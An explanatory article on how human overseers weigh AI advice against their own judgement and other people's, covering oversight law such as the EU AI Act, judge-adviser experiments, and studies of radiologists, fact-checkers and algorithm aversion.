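# How far human overseers trust AI judgement compared with their own and other people's

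## What an overseer decides, and why starting trust matters

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems recommend decisions in hospitals, courts, schools and employment offices, and often a person makes the final decision. An overseer is a person with the authority to accept, change or reject an AI system's decision or advice. Before they start the job, overseers may presume that a machine's judgement is inadequate, or that it is better than their own, or they may trust it about as far as its record warrants. Psychologists, engineers, computer scientists and lawyers have studied these attitudes because the attitudes affect which machine errors overseers catch and which good recommendations they reject.

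Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm in Poland's public employment offices sorted job seekers into three categories, using data such as age, education and work history. The category determined how much support each person received. Client advisers had the authority to override the algorithm, according to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor. An adviser might meet a man whom the algorithm has put in a category that gets little support, and think after talking to him that he needs a good deal. Nobody can check which of them is right until months later, so she has to decide using her impression of the man, the algorithm's category, and what she already believed about the algorithm and herself.

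Those prior beliefs are her default trust, meaning how far she would rely on a source before examining the case at hand. Some arithmetic shows how much can hang on it. Reduce the question to two possible answers, so that when adviser and algorithm disagree exactly one of them is right, and suppose that they make their mistakes independently. If the adviser is right with probability p and the algorithm with probability q, then the chance that the algorithm is right, given a disagreement, is

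q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)].

Take an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time and an algorithm that is right 80 per cent of the time. The formula gives 63 per cent, so she should give way unless she knows something about this man that the algorithm's data leave out. If she presumes that the algorithm is right only 60 per cent of the time, the formula gives 39 per cent and she keeps her own view. Nothing about the man differs between the two calculations. (Independence is a simplification. If the two tend to err on the same cases, a disagreement favours the more accurate of them even more strongly.)

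*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier models in which reliance depends on what people stand to gain or lose, as well as on how correct they think the system is and how correct they think they are themselves.

### Three comparisons

The adviser is weighing the AI against herself. A good deal of research on trust in AI asks something else, and the subject mixes together three comparisons:

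- AI against oneself
- AI against another person
- oneself against another person

When an adviser keeps her own view despite a machine's advice, she may be prejudiced against machines, or she may be just as ready to dismiss a colleague's advice. Ibrahim and colleagues list both kinds of reason for ignoring good machine advice. People may overestimate their own abilities, which would also make them discount a human's advice. Or they may distrust machines in particular, because of past errors, because they cannot see how the system works, or because automation made them uncomfortable to begin with. To tell these causes apart, an observer also has to know how the same person responds to equally good advice from a human.

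An adviser may trust an algorithm less than herself but more than a colleague, so she can look dismissive of AI in one comparison and keen on it in the other. Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation mean relying less or more on a machine than on an equally good human adviser, so neither term settles whether she will override the algorithm. Policy debates often concern how far people trust AI compared with themselves. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) quotes a European Parliament opinion warning that people might come to trust AI "more than their own judgement".

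Which comparison matters depends on who is deciding what. The adviser needs to know how the algorithm's record compares with her own. Her manager, who is choosing whether a second opinion should come from software or another adviser, needs to compare the AI with another person.

### Trust and reliance

Whether the adviser trusts the algorithm is a separate question from whether she overrides it. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire, while reliance is behaviour, which they measure by what a person does with the advice.

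In Poland, an adviser could have given the algorithm the lowest trust score on the form and still accepted every category it assigned. According to the EDPS, advisers had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Something similar happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019 and compared tax and welfare records to find overpayments. Many employees passed the resulting debt notices without proper review, under pressure from targets that favoured volume over accuracy, and they didn't need to trust the system to work that quickly.

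Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people may also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. The EDPS adds that an operator may avoid overriding a recommendation for fear of the consequences if it later proves correct.

High trust can mislead just as low trust can. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, observe that someone may report high trust in a system because it agrees with them. An employer learns little from this about what the person will do when the system disagrees, which is when oversight is needed. They reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. They concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people manage this.

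Their argument is mainly about what the different measures can capture, so questionnaires still have value. They may help explain an override that a log only records. But 20 of the 22 studies used laypeople or crowd workers, who have no local manager to answer to and no waiting room to deal with. Attitude and behaviour probably differ more in a real office than in these experiments.

### Four outcomes

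Once the right answer is known, each decision falls into one of four boxes.

| | Overseer accepts the advice | Overseer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

More or less trust, by itself, only changes how many recommendations an overseer accepts. Suppose the algorithm is right in 80 cases out of 100. An overseer who accepts everything makes 20 errors of over-reliance and none of under-reliance. If she becomes suspicious and rejects one recommendation in ten, but can't tell the bad ones from the good, on average she will prevent two errors by rejecting wrong recommendations and create eight by rejecting right ones.

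That might still be a good trade if accepting wrong advice does more than four times as much damage as rejecting right advice, which is the break-even point with these numbers. Above that ratio, however, an overseer who cannot tell good advice from bad would do best to reject all of it, and the office might as well switch the system off. To reduce both errors at once, she has to doubt the advice in the cases where it is wrong.

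The table doesn't show whether an overseer who accepts right advice had already reached the same answer, in which case the advice made no difference. For this reason, 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review recorded people's own judgement before showing them the AI's. The table also doesn't cover an adviser who correctly rejects a wrong category but then picks another wrong one, which can happen when there are three categories, as in Poland.

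Researchers were writing about both errors long before current AI. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described how engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, yet still ask the operator to check that it is working. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named the errors misuse (relying on automation too much) and disuse (relying on it too little), terms that are still in use, and treated them as opposite failures. Lee and See (2004) connected these failures to trust. They argued that trust should match how reliable the automation actually is, so persuading people to trust a poor system more makes things worse. They also held that trust guides how much people rely on automation but does not fully determine it.

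### What the rules assume

Much European law on overseers addresses misuse. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include certain uses in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings, and AI in some regulated products. *Article 14*, the European Commission's text of the oversight provision as consolidated on 27 July 2026, requires the provider (the company that develops the system) to supply it in a form that lets overseers understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. Overseers must also be able to keep in mind that people may tend to trust the output automatically or too much. The Act calls this tendency automation bias, a term researchers use for following wrong machine advice or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it.

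Article 14 does not ask overseers to stay aware of the opposite error, which is rejecting good output. The closest requirement is that they understand what the system can do, which might help someone who underrates it. Laux and Ruschemeier note that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and they found little in the drafting history to explain the choice. They suggest that legislators may prefer to tolerate human error as long as decision-making power does not shift to machines.

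That preference has some merit, but Laux and Ruschemeier also see how it could do harm. It would give providers a reason to design systems that encourage doubt, for instance by telling overseers that an output may be unreliable. The resulting mistakes would harm the organisation using the system and the people whose cases overseers wrongly changed. For example, a job seeker could miss out on useful help because an adviser rejected a correct recommendation.

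Their main criticism is that the explicit duty to make overseers aware of automation bias falls on providers, who control the interface and the instructions. Psychologists trace the bias to a wider range of causes, including tiredness, workload, training, accountability and the social setting, and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls most of them. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will think adding a notice is enough to meet their own duty. In the Polish offices, a notice would not have shortened the queues or changed managers' views on overrides.

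They also argue that the Act gives design too small a role. A design that invites over-reliance does not count towards classifying a system as high-risk. Worse, a provider can assess its own system as not high-risk on the ground that it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. Article 14 then does not apply, even if people defer to the system in practice.

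Laux and Ruschemeier would like the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on human–AI interaction, including all the relevant biases. In August 2026, the German standards body DIN published a draft standard on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework*. It has headings for awareness of automation bias and for testing for it, which goes further than a notice, but no heading mentions under-reliance.

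The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Most were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as education and asylum, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, a type of system already on the market can stay there without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly. The delay was partly due to missing standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management.

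Data-protection law already applies, and its restrictions depend on whether a human really took part in the decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In its SCHUFA judgment, on credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice held that a decision can count as automated if it draws decisively on a machine's score, even if a person has the formal power to depart from that score. Laux and Ruschemeier infer that an organisation could satisfy the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions in this sense. *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, the British regulator, similarly treats a decision as solely automated when it has "no meaningful human involvement". According to the legal blog Inside Privacy's summary of the ICO's report on recruitment, many employers have failed to recognise automated decisions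 in their own hiring. They described their tools as decision support, but often no person was meaningfully involved.

A test of involvement can miss disuse, because an overseer who rejects good advice is still involved. The EDPS sets a stricter standard, defining meaningful oversight as involvement that improves the quality of decisions. It adopts four conditions for effective oversight: overseers need the technical means to intervene, the information to evaluate the system's decisions, real authority to override, and intentions that fit the role. The Polish advisers had formal authority to override, but some of their managers discouraged or prohibited its use. Even an adviser who met all four conditions could still override good advice because she rates her own judgement too highly.

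## Trusting one's own judgement over advice

Psychologists measured how people take advice from each other long before AI systems gave any, and researchers now use much the same method to study advice from machines.

### The judge-adviser experiment

In a judge-adviser experiment, one person (the judge, often a student) makes a decision, and an adviser offers an opinion that the judge is free to ignore.

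Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked undergraduates for the dates of historical events. After students had answered every question, the computer showed each question again with the student's own estimate and one from another student, identified only by a letter. In Yaniv's sample question, about the year the Suez Canal opened, the student's first estimate is 1905 and the adviser's is 1830. The student then gave a second estimate, which could be the same as the first. Final estimates with smaller errors than average earned a small bonus, which gave students a reason to use the advice well.

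Weight on advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that a person moves after seeing the advice:

weight on advice = (final − first) / (advice − first).

Someone who first estimates 100, sees advice of 140 and settles on 112 has moved 12 of the 40 units towards the advice, so her weight on advice is 0.30. Ignoring the advice gives 0, adopting it gives 1, and averaging the two estimates gives 0.5.

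The measure makes sense when the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the advice, as it did in over 95 per cent of trials in Yaniv's first study. Outside that range, it can be misleading. If someone starts at 100, sees advice of 102, thinks again and settles on 105, her weight is 2.5, although the advice may have had little to do with the change. If the advice equals her first estimate, the formula divides by zero. The measure also doesn't capture any confidence she gained because the adviser agreed with her.

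Researchers adjust the measure in various ways. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment, excludes trials where the advice was less than five units from the first forecast, then sets remaining ratios below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. This keeps a few extreme trials from distorting the average, but raising negative ratios to 0 also hides the difference between people who moved away from the advice and people who ignored it.

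Students in Yaniv's first study usually stayed near their first answer and occasionally moved most of the way to the adviser's. The weight they gave the advice was about 0.3 or less in 58 per cent of trials and about 0.7 or more in 22 per cent. The mean weight of 0.27 does not show this variation.

### How people discount human advisers

Whether 0.27 is too low depends on how good the advice was. The Suez Canal opened in 1869, so the student's answer in the sample question was 36 years too late and the adviser's was 39 years too early. Averaging the two answers would have put her within two years of the right one. With a weight of 0.27 on the advice, she would have answered 1885, which is 16 years too late. Errors rarely cancel this closely, but averaging independent estimates reduces random error in the long run.

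If two estimates are independent and unbiased, the best weight on advice is the judge's error variance divided by the sum of both error variances. Equally accurate people should therefore give each other's estimates a weight of 0.5. If the adviser's typical error is half the judge's, the best weight is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter, notes that even equal weighting can be a form of discounting when the adviser is an expert. An overseer who moves halfway towards a much more accurate AI's estimate may seem open-minded but still give it too little weight.

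Yaniv's advisers were students from the same population as the judges. They were slightly more accurate, with an average error of about 50 years, compared with 56 for the judges' first estimates. Using the true answers, he calculated that the best weight would have averaged 0.44. Of the 30 students, 28 had a mean weight below 0.5.

Psychologists call this egocentric discounting: giving one's own judgement more weight than its accuracy warrants, whoever the adviser is. Yaniv and Kleinberger found it in earlier experiments on human advice (*Advice Taking in Decision Making*, 2000). According to Yaniv's later summary, participants could tell good advice from poor but discounted both. Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that advisers' reputations formed quickly and were probably easier to lose than to gain. So people lose faith in human advisers after a few mistakes, as they do with machines.

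The most consistent finding in research on how people use advice is that they give it too little weight, according to *Seeking advice*, a paper on how people gather opinions. People usually move their answer about a third of the way towards the adviser's, according to a 2006 review by Bonaccio and Dalal, cited in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). But people don't always discount advice. In the 2026 paper's five experiments, people with access to AI advice almost stopped withholding judgement, even though the advice was usually wrong.

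Lim and O'Connor (1995) gave people a statistical forecast to combine with their own. Yaniv reports that participants gave their own forecast about twice as much weight, which left about a third for the statistical one. People typically give a human adviser's advice about the same weight. The tasks differed too much for a fair comparison, but anyone who saw only the statistical experiment might have concluded that people distrust formulas.

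#### Who discounts most, and why

Discounting advice makes some sense, because when a person who knows the subject hears a very different answer, the adviser may well be wrong. In Yaniv's first study, the more knowledgeable half of the students gave advice a weight of 0.20, and the less knowledgeable half gave it 0.33. In a second study, with 48 students, Yaniv varied how far the advice was from the student's first estimate. The more knowledgeable students gave a weight of 0.33 to near advice, 0.27 to advice at a middle distance and 0.17 to far advice. The other students' weights stayed between 0.44 and 0.53, with no clear pattern.

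This is awkward for an overseer, because good advice could help most when the disagreement is large. Distant advice still had an effect despite its lower weight. The near advice was 24 years away on average and the far advice 94, so the knowledgeable students moved roughly 8 years toward the near advice and 16 toward the far advice.

Discounting advice also reduced accuracy less than one might expect. Advice cut the average error in the first study by about a fifth. If every student had given it an extra 0.17 of weight, the gap between the actual and best average weights, errors would have fallen by only another 3 to 6 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from considering a second opinion at all. The same reluctance would probably reduce accuracy more if the adviser were much more accurate.

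Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know their own reasons for an answer but not the adviser's, so their own view seems better supported. He prefers this explanation to vanity or a dislike of backing down, because the students he tested answered privately, had money at stake and didn't have to justify themselves. Vanity also wouldn't easily explain why those who knew less took more advice. Many overseers do have to justify themselves, though, so commitment to a first opinion may matter more in a clinic or a benefits office than it did in his laboratory.

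If this explanation is right, people who have not yet formed a view should discount advice less. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) tested this with questions such as the number of calories in an orange. They kept some participants from forming an opinion before seeing other people's estimates. These participants weighted the estimates without the usual bias and were more accurate, though less confident. In the standard experiment, people give a first estimate so that researchers can measure how much they change it after seeing advice, but giving that estimate may also make them less willing to change it.

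Yaniv's explanation would cover an algorithm as well as a colleague, since an employment adviser can't see the reasoning of either.

### Separating distrust from overconfidence

The weight-on-advice measure doesn't work well for yes-or-no questions, where there is often no halfway point to move to. It also doesn't show whether a person moved too little toward the advice because she underrated the adviser or overrated herself. Economists have tried to solve both problems by asking people for probabilities.

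Suppose that an AI puts the probability of "yes" at x, and that the overseer's own evidence supports a probability of s. After seeing both, she reports p. Suppose also that yes and no were equally likely before anyone looked (a neutral prior), and that her evidence and the AI's are independent once the true answer is fixed. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds:

p/(1 − p) = [x/(1 − x)] × [s/(1 − s)].

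Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum. The logarithm of the odds, log(x/(1 − x)), is written logit x. It is zero at a probability of 0.5, positive above it and negative below. To allow for human error, economists add two weights, following a model that David Grether published in 1980:

logit p = b·logit x + c·logit s.

The Bayesian benchmark is the belief someone would reach by weighting each piece of information by its true reliability, which corresponds here to b = c = 1. An overseer treats the AI's estimate as weaker evidence than it is if b is below 1, and her own evidence as stronger than it is if c is above 1.

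Two experiments estimated these weights. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) studied professional radiologists reading chest X-rays, and *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) studied members of the public checking facts online. The second paper's figures here come from its January 2026 revision.

If the AI gives a probability of 0.8 and the overseer's own evidence supports 0.4, the AI's odds are 4 to 1 and hers are 2 to 3. Multiplying these gives Bayesian odds of 8 to 3, or a probability of about 0.73. The table also shows how low her own estimate would have to be for her to answer "no" despite the AI's 0.8.

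| | b | c | Final probability in this case | Answers "no" if own estimate is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Radiologists | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Fact-checkers | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.61 | 0.33 |

Both groups would reject the AI's answer too readily, but for different reasons. In this model, the radiologists gave the AI about a quarter of the weight it deserved and their own view slightly less than full weight. The fact-checkers weighted the AI much more accurately, but they treated their own evidence as far stronger than it was, so it outweighed the AI's answer.

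An employer could not tell from a record of overrides whether an overseer undervalues the AI or overvalues her own judgement. Let b be the weight she gives the AI's recommendation and c the weight she gives her own judgement, where 1 is the correct weight for each. With a neutral prior, whether she answers yes or no depends only on the ratio of b to c, so an overseer with b = 0.5 and c = 1 rejects exactly the same recommendations as one with b = 1 and c = 2. Showing the first overseer how accurate the AI has been might help her, but the second already knows that and needs to see her own record. A log of judges overriding risk scores is ambiguous in the same way. To distinguish the two cases, researchers need to know how confident people are and how often they are right without the AI.

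### Radiologists

The radiology experiment involved 227 professionals, most of whom worked for companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers. They assessed past patients with and without clinical histories, and with and without predictions from CheXpert, an academic AI system for reading chest X-rays. The researchers measured accuracy against the pooled opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. Some participants assessed the same patient in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones.

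CheXpert was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When they could see the AI's predictions, the gap between those and their own shrank by about 18 per cent, but on average they became no more accurate. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their errors by 4 per cent.

The low value of b can't explain this by itself. A radiologist who only underweights good advice still moves in the right direction, so her assessments should improve somewhat. In the experiment, the AI's predictions improved assessments when it was confident that a condition was absent, but made them worse when it was unsure.

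Agarwal and colleagues traced the damage to a second error: radiologists treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, even though the two overlap because both come from the same X-ray. Suppose both give a probability of 0.8 because of the same shadow on the lung. Multiplying the odds gives 0.94, but if the AI saw nothing that the radiologist missed, the right answer is still 0.8. In about a fifth of assessments, treating the AI as independent pointed the update in the wrong direction. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this error and finds that the amount of overlap helps determine whether AI advice improves or impairs a person's decisions.

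This makes b = 0.26 harder to interpret. It comes from the model that fitted best, in which radiologists ignore the overlap. A model that took account of the overlap, and of the other conditions visible on the X-ray, put b at 0.49, though it fitted the data much less well. The radiologists underweighted the AI in both models, but the size of the shortfall depends on the model. (The researchers also entered the AI's prediction as the evidence it adds to the base rate for the condition. This equals logit x only with a neutral prior, so the worked case above illustrates the weights and wouldn't predict the reading of a particular scan.)

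In a closing survey, few of the radiologists expressed distrust of the system. Only 16 per cent thought it inaccurate, and 13 per cent thought it unlikely to help in practice. They had also seen 50 example cases with the AI's output, as well as figures on its performance.

The researchers then worked out who should decide each case, counting both errors and the cost of a radiologist's time. The best arrangement gave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who could not see its prediction, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance. Radiologists also took about 4 per cent longer when they saw the AI's predictions.

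### Fact-checkers

The fact-checking experiment had two stages. In the first, 1,501 people in the United States each judged 30 statements that annotators had written from Wikipedia pages. They saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true, used a slider to give their own, and then learned whether it was true. They could search the web, and more accurate answers earned more money.

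The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no internet access in this experiment. The researchers calibrated its estimates so that, for example, about 80 per cent of the statements rated at 0.8 were true. They explained this to participants and checked that they had understood.

Participants classified 73.5 per cent of statements correctly, almost the same as the 73.3 per cent they would have scored by copying the AI. When the AI's estimate was 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss, they were right 62 per cent of the time. But they lost this advantage when the AI was fairly sure, and would have done better to follow it whenever its estimate was below 0.33 or above 0.69.

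This suggested a policy of selective automation, in which the AI decides the cases where it is confident and people decide the rest. In the second stage, 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each of five policies.

| Who decides | What people see | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| People | Only the overall share of true statements | 68.9% |
| People | The AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| People | A simplified estimate with three levels | 72.5% |
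| AI when confident, otherwise people | Only the share of true statements among those left to them | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people | The AI's estimate | 74.9% |

Showing people the AI's estimate improved their results by about 3.5 percentage points, unlike in radiology. Having the AI handle the confident cases instead of people added another 2.6 points. With the AI handling those cases, showing people its estimate for the remaining ones made no detectable difference. The three-level signal worked as well as the full one.

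Agarwal and colleagues accept that society may want a person to make every decision, in which case the best of these policies is to show that person the AI's estimate. In this experiment, that policy was 2.6 points less accurate than selective automation. It also took more human time, about 45 seconds per statement compared with an average of 20 under selective automation, counting automated statements as zero.

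#### Did people stop trying?

The fact-checkers put less effort into checking for themselves when they saw the AI's estimate. They spent about 4 seconds less on each statement and reported using outside sources for 63 per cent of statements, down from 69 per cent. The drop in effort was larger when the AI was confident. In the first stage, people spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement that the AI rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 0.5.

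The researchers estimated that the drop in effort lowered the accuracy of people's unaided judgement by only 0.1 percentage points overall, but by 2.7 points on the rare statements that the AI rated very likely false. Some reduction in effort is sensible anyway, since a person with a reliable adviser has less need to search for evidence.

#### Splitting the error in two

To separate overconfidence from neglect of the AI, the researchers needed to know what people would have thought without its help. They measured people's own evidence from the answers given under the policy that showed no estimate for individual statements, rescaling those answers to match how often they turned out to be true. For people who did see an estimate, they assumed that those who gave higher probabilities had stronger evidence of their own. They then matched the two groups by rank to infer how people combined their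 own evidence with the AI's.

People gave far too much weight to their own evidence and slightly too little to the AI's. A perfect Bayesian with the same information would have been 2.2 percentage points more accurate. Correcting overconfidence alone added 1.7 points, while correcting neglect of the AI alone added 0.1. Gaining the remaining 0.4 points presumably requires correcting both errors. In an August revision of the paper, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) still conclude that overconfidence matters more.

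The first-stage ratings also show, without the need for a model, that participants were too sure of themselves. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29 per cent were true, and of those they rated as definitely true, 16 per cent were false.

The exact split does need one, and it depends on some strong assumptions:

- A single number can sum up a person's own evidence.
- Seeing the AI's estimate changes that evidence only through the effort the researchers measured, which was time spent, use of outside sources and clicks on a search link.
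- People who put in the same effort have equally good evidence on average.
- Everyone combines their own evidence with the AI's by the same rule, and stronger evidence always leads to a higher answer.

The second assumption would fail if people who saw a confident AI spent just as long searching but looked mainly for support for its answer. The last assumption looks doubtful because the students in Yaniv's study mostly stuck to their own answers but sometimes adopted the adviser's almost entirely. If some fact-checkers ignored the AI while others copied it, matching the rankings would pair up the wrong people. The researchers also registered only the comparison of the five policies in advance, not this analysis. The finding that overconfidence was the larger problem seems fairly certain for this group, but the ratio of 17 to 1 is much less certain.

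### Professionals and amateurs

The researchers guess that the two groups differed because professionals such as radiologists may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, whereas amateurs overestimate themselves but are more open to advice. Yaniv's results loosely fit this explanation, since his more knowledgeable students took less advice.

It remains a guess, because the experiments differed in many other ways. The fact-checkers learned the right answer after every statement, so they could find out how good the AI was, while the radiologists had only the examples at the start. The own-evidence weight also measures slightly different things. For fact-checkers, it compares their answers with what their evidence supported. For radiologists, it compares their answers with the ones they gave without AI, so a radiologist who was equally overconfident both times could still score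 close to 1. The radiology team did get similar results after correcting for this kind of miscalibration, which makes it less likely that the radiologists had the same problem as the fact-checkers and the measure missed it.

The model may also be too simple. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 people photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. Participants then saw an AI's judgement of whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and could revise their answer. This produced 60,252 pairs of beliefs.

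In the b and c model, the same advice should change a person's probability most when she is undecided and very little when she is nearly certain. Participants changed their probabilities most when the AI contradicted a strong opinion, and hardly at all when it confirmed one. Two other models predicted their answers better. In one, people move a fixed share of the way towards a typical belief that fits the recommendation, which is close to the old idea of a weight on advice. In the other, people who already agree with the AI keep their belief, and the rest move part of the way to the nearest belief that agrees with it. This AI gave a verdict without a probability, so the results don't apply directly to the radiologists or the fact-checkers. They are still a reason to treat b and c as rough summaries of behaviour.

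Neither the radiologists nor the fact-checkers received the same advice from a human, so even an exact value of b would not show whether their reluctance was specific to machines.

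## Trusting a machine compared with trusting another person

To find out whether someone is reluctant to trust machines in particular, researchers give her a human alternative. They may ask her to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and another person's, or show her the same advice labelled as human or machine and measure how far she moves towards it. The experiments in two especially well-known papers compared different things, though people usually cite one paper as proof that we avoid algorithms and the other as proof that we prefer them.

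Psychologists believed that people avoid algorithms well before 2015. According to *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies in 1954 that compared human and statistical predictions of outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that the statistical formulas did better. A review of 136 studies in 2000 found that formulas outperformed people by about 10 per cent on average. Clinicians reacted to Meehl's results with disbelief. According to *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), stories about such reactions became received wisdom, and decades passed before anyone tested whether people generally react this way.

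### What counts as algorithm aversion

Strictly defined, algorithm aversion means trusting a machine less than an equally good human adviser, and algorithm appreciation means trusting it more. Someone who rejects a machine because the human adviser is better is therefore not showing aversion, and neither is someone who ignores advice from machines and colleagues alike.

Many researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" more loosely. *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2021) collected definitions from 24 papers published between 2015 and 2020. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova define aversion as ignoring a tool's recommendations after seeing that the tool can be wrong. Commerford and colleagues define it as discounting a computer's advice more heavily than identical advice from a human. A wider usage also covers the rejection of algorithms that people have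 never seen perform. The glossary entry *algorithm aversion* from bidt, a German institute for research on digital transformation, traces this usage to studies that found such aversion.

Suppose an employment adviser sees the algorithm put a client in the wrong category and ignores it from then on. She is averse by De-Arteaga and colleagues' definition, but she may not be by Commerford and colleagues' definition, because she might also have stopped listening to a colleague who made the same mistake. If she had ignored the algorithm before it made any mistakes, De-Arteaga and colleagues' definition would not cover her, but the wider definition would.

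Filiz and colleagues use a stricter definition of algorithm aversion, in which people know that the algorithm is more likely to succeed and still don't use it. In their experiment, participants played a business owner choosing who or what would provide a service: an algorithm with a 70 per cent chance of success or human experts with a 60 per cent chance. Participants earned €4 for a success, so choosing the experts cost them 40 cents on average. The service was driving, reading MRI scans or assessing criminal case files for some participants, and matchmaking, choosing recipes or forecasting the weather for others.

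People chose the human experts more often when a mistake would have serious consequences, which is when the machine's 10-percentage-point higher success rate would matter most. Filiz and colleagues call this a tragedy. It might also mean that participants cared about something besides the success rate, such as having a person who could be held responsible for a road death. Participants' own pay was the same in every version, so paying them did little to rule out this explanation.

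Studies also differ in whether the human alternative is an expert, a stranger or the participant herself. Egocentric discounting can affect the result only in the last case.

### After seeing the machine make mistakes

Dietvorst and colleagues asked whether watching a model work makes people trust it less. In their first study, 361 people, most of them in their early twenties, played admissions officers for a business school. They read the applications of real past students and forecast each student's percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more students, at $1 for every forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

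Before this choice, the researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned how accurate they were. Another saw how accurate the model was on 15 students, a third group saw both sets of results, and the fourth went straight to the choice.

People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although everyone would have earned more on average by doing so. The same thing happened in two online studies, with 410 and 1,036 participants, in which people ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers. There the model's advantage was much larger, since people's errors were nearly twice the size of the model's. (The researchers ran the larger study because some similar experiments before the smaller one had given weaker results.)

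In the earlier studies, participants could have rejected the model because they were overconfident in their own judgement. In another study, 354 new participants chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part in the admissions study. As before, seeing the model perform made them less likely to choose it. Overconfidence in oneself can't explain a preference for a stranger, so this is the best evidence in the paper that the effect concerns machines.

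Across all five studies, 741 people saw both the model's results and the human's, and 83 per cent of them saw the model outperform the human. Four of the studies varied what people saw. In three of these, even people who had seen the model outperform the human chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, and chance would not readily explain the difference. In the fourth, the smaller airline study, the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

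#### Was the loss of confidence warranted?

In the admissions study, people who had seen no results thought the model would get within five percentiles of the truth 47 per cent of the time. Those who had seen both the model's results and their own guessed 37 per cent, which was closer but still far above the true figure of about 18 per cent. People also overestimated their own accuracy. Those who had seen no results guessed 37 per cent for their own forecasts, and those who had seen both sets guessed 32 per cent, when the true figure was about 14 per cent.

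The larger airline study shows the same pattern. People with no experience of the task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. The true averages were 6 and 2. People who had seen both the model's performance and their own gave estimates roughly half as high, at 16 and 9. These estimates were more realistic, but people still expected the model to do better than they would.

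Even among participants in this study who thought the model more likely than themselves to make a perfect forecast, those who had seen its results bet on it less often (55 per cent) than those who had not (63 per cent). Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human forecaster chose the human. To decide well, they needed to know which forecaster was better, and learning that the model was worse than they had imagined didn't tell them that.

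This may be partly because participants thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this has a reason to forgive a human error, because it may not happen again. In the admissions study, however, people's average error was about 27 percentile points in both the practice round and the paid round.

In the admissions study, participants who chose their own forecasts over the model's lost only about 40 cents across ten forecasts, and some may have accepted that loss because they wanted to make the forecasts themselves. Participants also had to use one forecaster for all ten students. An overseer can usually accept some of an algorithm's recommendations and reject others, so she need not abandon it altogether because of its mistakes.

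### The same advice under two labels

In a label experiment, researchers show everyone the same judgement and vary only whether they attribute it to a person or a machine. Logg and colleagues combined this design with the judge-adviser method. The advice was an average of earlier participants' estimates, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it to either other people or an algorithm.

| Task | Participants | Weight on advice labelled human | Weight on advice labelled algorithm |
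|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Forecast songs' positions in the US charts | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predict how much one stranger would like another | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

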